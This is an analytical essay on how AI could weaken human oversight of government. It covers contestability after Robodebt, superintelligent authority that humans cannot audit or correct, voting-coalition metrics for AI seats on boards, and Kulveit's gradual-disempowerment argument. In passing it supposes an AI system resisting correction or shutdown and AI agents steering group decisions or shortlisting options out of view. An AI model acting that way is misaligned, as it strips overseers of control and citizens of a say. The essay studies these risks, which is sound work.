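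Reversal took more than four years from the start of the scheme, and over two and a half years from Carney's first ruling. The scheme only partly met the conditions for contestability. Recipients knew that they had a debt, but many did not know how the department had calculated it. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but its rulings in individual cases did not lead to a change in the rule. The register proposed in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* would have addressed this, because a published list of the cases the department lost would have shown other recipients and journalists how the tribunal had ruled on averaging.

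Robodebt involved only arithmetic that anyone could follow. If a similar scheme ran in a country where the department, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the legal aid lawyers all relied on one AI system, and that system accepted averaged income as proof, the debts would be harder to challenge. The ombudsman would probably fare worst. The royal commission found that officials misled his office in 2017 even without such a system, and with one he would have no separate analysis to compare with theirs. A tribunal member who asked the system to check a debt would get the department's answer again. Lawyers who asked it which cases were worth bringing might never file Amato's, and then no judge could rule on it.

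The recipients would be the hardest challengers to disable. A bank statement that shows no wages in April contradicts the department whatever software anyone uses, and campaigners who collect hundreds of such statements can show a pattern. A common AI system might also have helped. The government's lawyers had identified the problem in 2014, but officials went ahead anyway. If every recipient could have asked a competent assistant in 2016 whether the debt was lawful, the scheme might have collapsed within months. Reliance on the same AI weakens challenges when the system is wrong on the point in dispute and the challengers have no evidence from outside it.

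### How the right to challenge could wear out

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop in which people make demands of institutions, institutions process them, and people respond to the results. They identify seven ways AI could weaken this loop, several of which could happen without any AI misbehaving. Three of these seven affect contestability most directly.

AI could make decisions harder to challenge by flooding officials with more submissions than they can read. Writing an appeal or a comment on a proposed rule used to take effort, which kept the number manageable, and AI removes most of that effort. After the 2020 American election, activists swamped local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to take substantial staff time away from running elections to answer them. The activists did this without advanced AI, so the episode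 is good evidence that flooding works but weaker evidence of how much AI will add. An agency can use AI to sort the submissions, but then the sorting software influences who gets a hearing. The agency can also demand fees or more complicated forms, but these mainly deter people with little time or money.

The comments would also be harder to interpret. Officials have treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows something, but that inference fails once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest replacing open comment with platforms where people vote on short statements, or with panels of randomly chosen citizens. Both need a reliable way to check that participants are real people. They also change who can object, since a randomly chosen panel cannot help the one tenant the ranking harmed.

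Decisions may also become impossible to audit. A court can cross-examine an official about his reasons, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that the reasoning an AI system displays is what produced its answer. An AI system can also process millions of cases, far more than the hundreds an official handles and too many for people to review one by one. Trade secrets and contracts may keep investigators out even where suitable tools exist. Better methods for looking inside AI models would help only with unreliable explanations. Automated auditors might help with the volume, but people would have to understand and trust them. Carney, by contrast, needed only the statute and a calculation he could check by hand.

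A less visible loss occurs when a government buys an AI system and gets its developer's values with it. Developers write documents, often called constitutions or model specifications, that set out how a model should behave, including which requests it should refuse and how it should treat sensitive subjects. If a welfare ministry uses such a model to draft policy, the defaults in these documents affect which options look reasonable. No official chose these defaults, so there is no decision for a citizen to appeal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that this can happen even when alignment works as the developer intended.

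Governments can in principle avoid this danger by customising a commercial model, or by running and adapting one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite experiments in which representative groups of citizens drafted a model's constitution. The resulting models did about as well on safety as those with developer-written rules and showed less bias. But chips come from a narrow supply chain, officials tend to buy whatever is easiest to install, and someone must still decide whose values even a home-grown model should follow. The danger is therefore greatest for governments that lack technical staff or a settled way of making that choice.

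An appeals channel might also survive all this and make things worse by reassuring the public. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes an institution that sets up a register where people can object to automated decisions. People see that the institution logs and reviews objections, so they accept further delegation. They do not notice that the reviewers are AI systems too, or that almost no objection succeeds. Sahoo calls this "legitimacy laundering". He adds that registers need maintenance, expert auditors and people with the standing to complain, all of which become scarce as institutions lose capacity, so the procedure is weakest when people need it most. In his simulation, such measures delay a permanent loss of control but do not prevent it.

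Sahoo gives no example of the mechanism described. Robodebt is a partial one, since the tribunal kept cancelling individual debts while the rule behind them stayed in place, but it is unclear whether the tribunal's existence reassured anybody. The argument also depends on people overlooking the tiny success rate of appeals, which a good register would publish. A low rate could mean that appeals are a sham or that the original decisions were sound. Independent reviewers could tell which is true by rechecking a random sample of decisions that nobody had appealed.

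### When the governor is far more capable than the governed

Better procedures could in principle repair all these failures. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether there are other failures that they could not repair, using a deliberately favourable case. In this case, a superintelligent system, far more capable than any human institution at most tasks of government, holds authority over one limited matter, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep authority over everything else. The constitution lets people suspend, replace or abolish the system, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system tries to fulfil its mandate, so that whatever goes wrong is not simply a failure of alignment.

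He judges the arrangement on six dimensions. He first applies each to an existing institution, to see how it works where officials know more than the public but not incomparably more.

| Dimension | What it asks | Existing test case | Problem under superintelligent authority | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its power and decisions? | COMPAS in sentencing | The reasoning may be beyond any human | New theory |
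| Accountability | Can a forum question it and impose consequences? | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its answers | Technical progress, perhaps |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and emergency powers | It could resist if it chose to | Technical progress, perhaps |
| Non-domination | Can the governed contest what it does? | European Commission | It can always interfere at will | New theory |
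| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | EU national parliaments' objections | Its success invites ever more tasks | Better institutions |
| Institutional resilience | Does the rest of government survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost classes the failures of accountability and corrigibility as contingent, because research on understanding and controlling AI might fix them. The other four failures are structural, meaning they would occur in any version of the arrangement. Two of those four still look like familiar problems of institutional design. Several systems that check one another could reduce dependence on any one of them, and independent courts could enforce the limits of a system's mandate, although legislators impressed by its record might keep lawfully extending those limits.

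For legitimacy and non-domination, however, the gap in ability between AI and humans is itself the problem. On the view of legitimacy that Rost takes from John Rawls, power must rest on reasons that citizens can assess. COMPAS was opaque only because a company kept its formula secret, so disclosure would have fixed that. A determined reader can follow even a 200-page court judgment. But if a system governs well because it reasons in ways no human can, full disclosure would not help, and restricting it to reasons that people can follow would remove its advantage.

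Pettit's test has a similar problem. When an institution dominates people, reformers can restructure its oversight, narrow its mandate or replace its officials. These reforms don't remove the doorkeeper if his power comes from being permanently cleverer than everyone who might restrain him. Rost concludes that nobody has yet worked out what it would mean to contest such an authority.

Central banks are subject to several largely independent checks. A bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies before legislators, and politicians choose the governor's successor. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question the governor and politicians can still choose a new one. Rost argues that a very large gap would weaken these checks together, because they all require overseers who can judge performance for themselves. The same is true of legitimacy and non-domination. As with Robodebt,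 the problem is shared reliance, since several safeguards depend on one ability.

Even so, monetary policy is probably among the easier things to hand over, because the public can see whether prices are stable and compare that with the target the legislature set. Rost accepts that a system's record might justify its authority in such areas and suggests confining any superintelligent role to them, but he warns that the system might influence the figures people use to judge it. Courts are much harder. No later event shows that a judge read a contract correctly or set a fair sentence, so the losing party has little to go on except the reasons given. If she cannot assess them, she cannot tell whether the decision was tough luck or the product of a will indifferent to her interests.

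An obvious objection is that Rost assumes his conclusion, since he defines superintelligence as incomprehensible and then judges it by standards that require comprehension. He replies that his framework gives varied results for existing institutions, which a rigged one would not. That shows the framework can tell good human institutions from bad ones, but all of those institutions have human officials, so it does not show that the framework could have reached a different verdict on superintelligence. His other reply is better. He says the result exposes an assumption that political theory had never needed to state, and he asks in each case whether the arrangement or the theory is at fault. He also concedes that if AI reasoning turns out to be merely opaque, and researchers learn to translate it, the failure of legitimacy becomes an engineering problem.

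Rost considers only a single governing system, and notes that several with different aims might change his conclusions. A citizen might then challenge one system with the help of another of equal ability. She would have to trust her advocate without being able to check its reasoning, much as clients already trust lawyers, but she could see when the two systems disagreed and ask for a human ruling. If the same developer built both, she would learn as little from their agreement as from a tribunal that checks a debt with the department's own software.

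## Counting who can decide: a formal model

A citizen who wants a decision changed has to find someone with the power to change it, which may be hard once software works alongside officials in many public bodies. For a body that makes collective decisions, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) suggests identifying the groups of members who could settle a matter if they agreed, and counting the humans in those groups. Boudreaux fears that many sensible handovers of decisions to AI could leave no person deciding. The two wrote the report because no widely accepted metrics track that kind of loss.

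### Decisive coalitions

The model uses tools from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. One of the field's founders, the Marquis de Condorcet, noticed in the 18th century that majority votes can go round in a circle. Suppose one councillor ranks a park first, a library second and a pool third. Another ranks them library, pool, park, and a third ranks them pool, park, library. Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park.

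In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow stopped examining voting methods one at a time and asked what any reasonable method would have to look like. His answer used the idea of a decisive coalition. A coalition here is any subset of the members, whether or not they have made a pact. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, give the exact definition. A coalition M is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y,

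(every member of M strictly prefers x to y) ⇒ (the group strictly prefers x to y),

whatever everyone else wants. The coalition is minimal if it would lose this power by losing any one member.

On a health board with nine members who always attend and vote by simple majority, any five who agree can carry a motion, so every group of five or more is decisive. The minimal decisive coalitions are the groups of exactly five. There are 9!/(5! × 4!) = 126 of them, and each member belongs to 70.

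This equality is part of the appeal of majority rule. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only method of choosing between two options that accepts any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to changes of mind. The second condition, usually called anonymity, means that swapping votes among voters leaves the result unchanged (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). But it also means that if an AI system takes a person's seat and casts the same vote, the replacement can't be detected from the result.

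### Three metrics and the same nine seats

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition.

The distribution concerns which groups can decide and who belongs to them. Suppose the health board gives its chair three votes, so that a motion needs six votes out of eleven. The chair can now win with any three colleagues (56 combinations), while a motion she opposes needs six of the other eight members (28 combinations). She belongs to two-thirds of the minimal coalitions and each other member to half, so power has moved towards her even though nobody has lost a seat.

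The other two metrics are easier to understand by looking at how AI reduces human influence, according to Moon and Boudreaux. One way is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold decision-making roles. If the board abolishes four seats because software now does their holders' work, three of the remaining five people can settle what once took five. Everyone on the board is still human, but the minimal coalitions have shrunk. A second way is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. If four of the nine seats go to AI systems, the minimal coalitions still have five members, but only one of the 126 is all human. If a fifth seat goes to an AI system, no all-human coalition remains, and one is all AI.

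The remaining mechanism is AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. Suppose the board is choosing a clinic site, and software cuts the list from 40 to 3 before the members see it.

| Change to the board | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people | 126 | 5 | 126 |
| Four seats abolished, five people left | 10 | 3 | 10 |
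| Four seats go to AI systems | 126 | 5 | 1 |
| Five seats go to AI systems | 126 | 5 | 0 |
| Nine people vote, AI shortlists 3 sites of 40 | 126 | 5 | 126 |

Moon and Boudreaux say the metrics can help detect accelerating losses, but the largest drops in the count come while people still have firm control. As AI systems take seats one at a time on a nine-member board that needs five votes to act, the number of five-member all-human coalitions falls from 126 to 56, 21, 6, 1 and then 0. The first AI seat accounts for more than half of the fall, although eight people can easily outvote one machine. The fifth removes only one coalition, but the four remaining people can then pass nothing without an AI vote. If the board needed six votes, people would lose the ability to act alone with the fourth AI seat, so any minimum human presence, which Moon and Boudreaux recommend for high-stakes bodies,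 would have to depend on the voting rule.

### Power over the options

A nine-member board choosing among 40 sites has 780 pairs to compare, but if software gives it a shortlist of three, only three pairs remain. The members may debate those three sites at length and vote unanimously, even though seven of them would have preferred a site they never saw. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux called this mechanism "practically invisible", because people do not know about the options the AI has excluded. Human clerks have always drawn up shortlists too, and the members could not study 40 sites properly. But unlike a clerk, the software may do this for every board in the country, with the same preferences each time.

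Whether the metrics register this depends on where the counting starts. All 126 coalitions are intact if it starts at the vote. If it starts with the 40 sites, five members who prefer site 17 to site 3 cannot secure site 17 unless the software lists it. They are no longer decisive by Bossert and Suzumura's definition, and neither are all nine members together. Every decisive group then includes the software. Including the software in the count requires knowing how the shortlist was made, which the minutes of the meeting alone do not show.

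It would help to count options as well as coalitions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a rule that turns its stakeholders' preferences into an outcome, and checks that rule against the conditions of social choice theory. One of these, non-imposition, requires that every option can win if people's preferences favour it. The paper also suggests measuring such yes-or-no conditions by degree. On the health board, the shortlist limits the members' votes to 3 of the 40 sites, or 7.5%, when they could otherwise select any of them.

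An agenda setter who can make one proposal after another has still more power. Suppose nine districts each receive $1 million and the setter wants the money for a project of its own. It first proposes giving five districts $1.1 million each, the other four nothing, and the project $3.5 million. It then proposes giving $100,000 to each of the four districts that now have nothing, $1.2 million to one of the five winners, and nothing to the other four, which leaves $7.4 million for the project. A third proposal of the same kind leaves the districts with $600,000 in total and the project with $8.4 million. Each proposal passes five to four because it gives every district in the majority more money than it had before the vote.

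These members are short-sighted, but *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) models voters who think ahead and finds that the setter still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium (every situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour). The result applies to human setters as much as to AI systems. It also suggests letting the members make proposals themselves, a remedy that does not depend on who holds the seats.

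### A single group that always decides

Moon and Boudreaux's model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Every group that can win then contains that coalition. In a nine-member body, for example, if the same three members must always agree and their agreement is always enough, the other six members' votes never affect the outcome.

In social choice theory, *Arrovian juntas* follows the philosopher Allan Gibbard in calling the smallest decisive set an oligarchy. Its members can impose whatever they agree on, and each can veto whatever they dislike. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship, which connects the end state to Arrow's theorem.

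The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a voting method. It should work for any preferences people might have. It should produce a consistent ranking with no circles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Nobody should be a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's. Arrow proved that with more than two options, no method meets all five conditions.

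One proof works by shrinking a decisive coalition. Suppose the coalition is split into parts A and B, and everyone else is in C. A ranks the options park, library, pool; B ranks them pool, park, library; and C ranks them library, pool, park. A and B both prefer the park to the library, and together they are decisive, so the group ranks the park above the library. If the group also ranks the park above the pool, A has prevailed alone, because B and C both prefer the pool. Otherwise, the pool ranks at least as high as the park and therefore above the library, which only B wanted. Either way, one part of the coalition has prevailed against everyone else. Arrow's conditions imply that a part able to do this for one pair of options can do it for every pair, so that part is itself decisive. Repeating the step leaves a single decisive person.

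Majority voting avoids this conclusion because its preferences can form circles. Bossert and Suzumura explain that if a method's strict preferences never form inconsistent chains, and it meets Arrow's other conditions apart from the ban on dictators, the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive. In a finite group, one smallest decisive coalition is therefore contained in all the others. On the health board, two majorities of five may share only one member, who cannot decide alone.

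So the end state has the same structure as the outcome in Arrow's theorem, but the theorem gives no reason to expect real institutions to move towards it. The theorem is about which conditions a voting method can meet at once, and most legislatures operate despite the risk of circles. The structure can also be harmless. If the board required unanimity, its only minimal coalition would be all nine members, each with a veto, and it would exactly fit the formal description of the end state, as would a jury that must be unanimous. The end state is alarming only if the coalition is small or made up of AI systems, and only if the end state is hard to leave. A board can vote to change its rules, so something outside the mathematics, such as people losing the skills to govern, would have to make the end state permanent.

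### Copies, proxies and followers

Counting each AI seat as a separate member may be badly wrong. Suppose the four AI seats on the board all run the same model and always vote alike. They are in effect one member with four votes. That member can win with any one of the five people, while the people can win without it only if all five agree. The 126 minimal coalitions become 6, and the AI system belongs to five of them. If it takes a fifth seat, it wins every vote alone, so the board reaches the end state with four people still on it.

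Absences make this worse. If two of the five people miss a meeting, the block of four outvotes the other three. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) offers a stricter measure of concentrated power that accounts for absences. The measure is the smallest group that can force the decision in every committee on which any of its members sit. On a board of nine independent equals, only the whole board meets this condition. If five of the nine are identical AI votes, that block meets it alone, whoever attends and whichever subcommittee it joins.

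The label "AI" also doesn't show whose wishes a seat carries out. Suppose four members are often away and each sends an AI system that votes exactly as instructed. The composition metric would show four AI seats and a single all-human coalition, although the members have lost no control. If another member secretly controlled all four seats, she would have five votes including her own and decide everything. That would be power concentration, with a person still in charge. And if an AI seat follows the combined preferences of 10,000 patients, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* describes, it might give more people a say than the member it replaced. A better test of who owns a seat is whose change of mind would change its vote. If no person's would, the seat belongs to the AI system, or to whoever trained it.

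Winning every vote doesn't prove that a member has power either. The encyclopedia's entry on Arrow describes Zelig, a committee member with no opinions of his own who adopts those of whoever sits closest. On a three-member committee that votes by majority, he and his neighbour always form a majority, so he meets Arrow's definition of a dictator even though he leads nobody. An AI member that is always on the winning side might likewise be controlling the board or only predicting its votes, and only cases where it initially disagreed with the others would show which.

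### Influence without a vote

An adviser has no seat. If five members favour building a clinic and four oppose it, an AI assistant that changes one supporter's mind reverses the result without changing any number in the table.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of influence. People interacted over several rounds with partners who might be human or AI, and could adopt the expressions their partners used. The more capable AI agents used consistent expressions from round to round and drew the groups towards a consensus that the agents led. When a weaker model kept changing its expressions, people converged more readily among themselves. Participants resisted expressions they believed came from an AI, but pressure to conform worked against that resistance once an expression was close to the group norm. People may defend their views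 more firmly when the decision matters far more, as with a hospital budget. Even so, the agents led these groups without any formal authority, so counting seats would not have revealed their influence.

Shared advice also weakens the main practical case for having nine members. Condorcet proved that if each member is right more often than not, and they judge independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them. If nine independent members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time. If all nine copy one adviser who is right 60% of the time, the board is also right only 60% of the time. But if the adviser is right 90% of the time, the board does better by copying the adviser than by voting independently. So the members have a good reason to give up their influence, and nobody will have much reason to complain while the advice is good.

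Dependence is harder still to count. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how people's own capability and how much they delegate change together. They assume that learning requires existing capability and practice, and that people forget what they do not use. With the model fitted to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, they find a critical threshold for the loss of human capability. Neither quantity appears in a list of coalitions, so a member who can no longer read a budget still belongs to 70 minimal coalitions. Boards could add a competence test to the count, but they would have to define a competent vote, and people have used such tests to keep others from voting.

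### Small groups and the people outside them

Under Moon and Boudreaux's size metric, a smaller decisive coalition is a sign of lost influence, but some decisions should be made by one person. The economist Amartya Sen argued that everyone should be decisive alone on some private matters, and the encyclopedia's example is which side to sleep on. A patient who refuses an operation is a minimal coalition of one, and few people would want her doctors to be able to outvote her.

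When Terry Carney ruled on a Robodebt case, he was a coalition of one, while whole departments stood behind the debt notices. A welfare recipient could get an unlawful debt cancelled at the tribunal, even though by size alone it looks like the more dangerous concentration of power. Including appeals in the count partly accounts for this. Suppose one official grants licences, and a refused applicant can appeal to a panel of three that decides by majority. Counting only the official gives rule by one person, while including the appeal gives any two panel members the last word. Neither count includes the applicant, who cannot grant herself a licence but is protected by her ability to make somebody else reconsider.

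A measure that starts from individuals could include her. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes adding up every person's power, giving most weight to those with least. Each person contributes a negative number that approaches zero as their power grows, so adding an all-powerful person would leave the total unchanged. Shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, and a right of appeal for people who have no other means of influence would raise it considerably. But someone has to estimate each person's power, which is much harder than counting seats.

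A board of nine people that met in secret and allowed no appeal would score well on Moon and Boudreaux's metrics. A nine-member board with five AI members that published its reasons and answered to a human court would have no winning all-human coalition, yet residents might well have more say under it.

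## The argument that governments and markets serve people because they need them

A board's voting rules determine who can decide, but they give the deciders no reason to care what anyone else wants. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments and firms have had such a reason all along, because they could not manage without people's work, money and cooperation. They call the result implicit alignment, and their case for gradual disempowerment rests on it. That case consists of six claims:

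1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them doing so. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
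4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to stay alive.

Claims 4 to 6 describe how a loss of influence would spread through competition, culture and other channels, and become complete. They matter much less if the first three claims are wrong. Claim 1 is modest because it concerns only whether people get what they want, not whether the result is just.

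It is harder to tell how much of the good behaviour in claim 2 comes from deliberate steering and how much from need. If voting alone would keep a government responsive, people would not be harmed when the government stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a modern society without this need, so the evidence has to come from places where part of it was missing.

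### What firms and governments need from people

Kulveit and colleagues use the coffee trade to explain why an economy with no ethical aims of its own produces things people want. Farmers, agronomists, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee to people most of them will never meet because they are paid to, and their customers can buy it because they earn wages too. Firms compete for the money that workers spend. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages, and unless another income replaced them, firms would look for customers elsewhere. Wages might not decline steadily. In one simulation, they rise for years and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

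Kulveit and colleagues put American consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and labour's share of GDP at around 60%, a level they describe as remarkably stable for over a century. The figures overlap because economists can count GDP either by who spends it or by who receives it. Consumer spending was still about 68% of GDP in 2025, but labour's share looks less stable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose main series covers businesses outside farming, put it at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947 and down from above 60% in 2000. The bureau's measure is narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues use, so comparing the two directly would exaggerate the fall. Most of the decline came before 2022, too early for chatbots to have caused it.

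Wages don't fund all consumption. If consumption is 70% of GDP and labour income is 60%, consumption worth at least 10% of GDP must be funded by profits, rents or borrowing, directly or through taxes and benefits. A high consumption share also doesn't prove that firms are serving most people. If a thousand families received all the profits of an automated economy and spent them freely, consumption might stay at 70% of GDP while firms switched from everyday goods to luxuries for those families.

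Governments need people for money, force and administration. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, though part of the income tax falls on investments. A government that depends on its people's earnings has a motive to educate them and keep them healthy. It also needs police and soldiers, who come from the population they control and can refuse orders. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusals constrain a government less when they are few. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, so the Chinese government imprisoned him and other officers carried out the order.

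Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this check by replacing soldiers and by helping governments predict unrest and stop it early. An AI police force would refuse an order only if its makers had designed it to.

### War, taxes and the vote

The historical case for claim 2 relies heavily on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". In his account, European rulers needed money and men to fight one another, and the people who could supply them bargained and obtained parliaments, courts and other concessions in return. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that states' reliance on citizens was a key reason they became more inclusive.

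Tilly's own comparisons complicate this argument. Rulers bargained where merchants and cities held wealth that was easy to move or hide. Russia had few merchants or cities, and the tsars obtained soldiers and grain by giving landlords power over serfs. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population and made labour scarce almost everywhere. English peasants won higher wages, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe bound peasants to the land. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers but gave them no rights.

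People therefore have influence only when their rulers need something from them and they can withhold it, by leaving, hiding, striking or refusing to fight. This narrows claim 2 but leaves claim 3 largely intact, because people whose work has no value gain no leverage by striking.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of Kulveit's paper, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He attributed the spread of democracy more to competition than to moral progress, because countries gained stronger armies and richer economies by schooling their people and letting them share in power.

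Scholars disagree about why elites gave up their monopoly on voting. In 2000 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites feared revolution. Handouts alone would not have calmed the population, because nobody would have trusted the rich to keep paying once the danger had passed. Giving poor people the vote made it believable that the payments would continue. In 2004 Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that many in the elite wanted a wider franchise even without a threat of revolution. With more voters, politicians could no longer win through private favours and had to offer public goods such as sewers, which the elite wanted too. Other scholars emphasise war. Britain, for example, gave the vote to all men over 21 and most women over 30 in February 1918, while it was still fighting with a mass army.

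If governments extended the vote because they feared revolution, an AI police force could remove that fear. If they did it because they needed mass armies, drones could remove that need. The argument that they did it to get sewers built is more hopeful, because the rich can catch cholera from the poor whether or not the poor work. But that reason would also disappear if the rich could live far enough from the poor.

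None of these theories explains why countries keep a wide franchise after the original reason for it has gone. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither country then took the vote away from young men. This is encouraging, but both governments still needed those men's labour and taxes.

### States that live on oil

Some governments have needed almost no tax from their people. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from abroad, usually by selling oil, and few of its people help produce that income. Specialists on the Middle East argue that such governments stay authoritarian because people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in how they are governed. These governments can also buy support and pay for more police.

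Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 (least democratic) to 10 and asked whether fuel exports predicted the score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it was a long-industrialised country, and the year. Each percentage point of GDP from fuel exports lowered the score by about 0.035, so Angola, where fuel exports were 45% of GDP, lost about 1.5 points. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. That fits the theory, since farming employs many people and gives the state little easily collected revenue.

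Oil did the most damage to democracy in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field worth $10 billion a year. If its income per head was $800 before the discovery, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points within five years. If its income per head was $8,000, the score would fall by 0.16.

Ross found only modest support for the idea that taxes in particular make governments accountable. When he added to his model the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on incomes, profits, goods and services, the oil effect shrank by 17%. The effect of taxes also faded when he looked two or three years ahead. Adding government spending reduced the oil effect by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. He also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who argued that harsh taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to parliaments, and who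 saw little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand democracy.

A bigger problem is that, as Ross reports in a footnote, the oil effect was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that in effect compares each country with itself over time. The original result might therefore reflect lasting differences between countries. For example, bad government may have kept other industries from growing, leaving a country dependent on oil.

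Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, supported this objection with data going back to 1800. They followed countries over time and found that greater reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarian rule, and in many tests was associated with more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually and found a pattern that matched the theory in only eight.

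Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and accepted the finding for the years before the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the money from oil. One estimate they cite puts governments' share of the profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974, after a wave of nationalisations. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross also criticised Haber and Menaldo for judging oil countries only against their own past. Most of those countries did become more democratic, but countries without oil improved much more.

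The size of this later effect is uncertain. When Andersen and Ross date the change to 1980, they estimate that a large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per head) lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. When they date it to 1984, they estimate a drop of 4.7 points. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause, because the records of it are not reliable enough.

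This research offers some reassurance about an established democracy that came to depend on AI profits. Andersen and Ross note that, in other studies, oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Norway, for example, became rich from oil and stayed a democracy.

But oil removes only part of a government's need for people. Saudi Arabia still needs policemen, clerks and soldiers, and most Norwegian adults work and pay high taxes. If AI supplied revenue, police and officials, a government would need people less than any oil state ever has. The oil studies therefore support claim 3 for countries that are already undemocratic but leave it largely untested for others.

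### People whose work nobody needs

Democracies spend a lot on pensioners, which is odd if governments look after people only because they need them. A little under half of all Americans have a job. The rest are mainly children, students, carers, the ill and the retired, and taxes on workers help to support many of them.

Several things protect pensioners. They vote in large numbers, workers expect to grow old themselves, and many people think the retired have earned their pensions. Workers can also defend pensions by striking. In late 1995 French railway workers stopped the trains for about three weeks over a reform plan, and the government dropped its changes to public-sector pensions.

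If almost nobody worked, the vote would protect people better in one respect, because almost every voter would gain from a higher tax on AI firms, whereas today a higher pension costs other voters money. The other protections would weaken. The owners of those firms would not expect to need benefits themselves, people who had never had a job could not say that they had earned a pension, and there would be no railway workers to go on strike. If elections no longer bound the owners, support would depend on their goodwill.

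How governments treat people who neither work nor vote gives a rough idea of what they provide out of goodwill. Britain bars most asylum seekers from working. In 2024–25 it gave those who cooked for themselves housing and about £49 a week, while the full state pension was about £221 a week. The comparison is imperfect, since asylum seekers are foreigners and many voters want fewer of them. Still, it suggests that people with no work and no vote can expect to survive in a rich democracy but not to share much of its wealth.

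Duvenaud told Wiblin that governments might also restrict the right to protest. He said they can tolerate protests today because most people have jobs and cannot block roads all day. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population were free all day, a state that allowed them to protest this way would collapse. Wiblin replied that, on this account, people would lose power because they had become such effective activists. Duvenaud agreed, and added that governments would no longer need to let people move about freely for work.

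Spain is a partial test of this argument. In the early 2010s it had mass protests and unemployment above 25%. It remained a democracy, although in 2015 it passed a law that allowed heavy fines for some kinds of protest. The test is only partial because most Spaniards still had jobs, so the government still needed them.

### Would owning the machines be enough?

Critics of the economic argument object that people can have an income without working. If AI did all the work, all income would go to the owners of the machines, who would be human because current law does not let AI systems own anything. Even if AI systems did earn wages, firms could copy the systems until wages fell to the cost of running the computers, and a government could tax whatever was left. The critics accept that wealth could become extremely concentrated, but they deny that humanity as a whole would be disempowered.

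The concentration would be severe unless governments intervened, because few people own much capital now. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the poorest half own about 1%. Even if the critics are right, most people would therefore lose their economic influence, though some humans would keep it.

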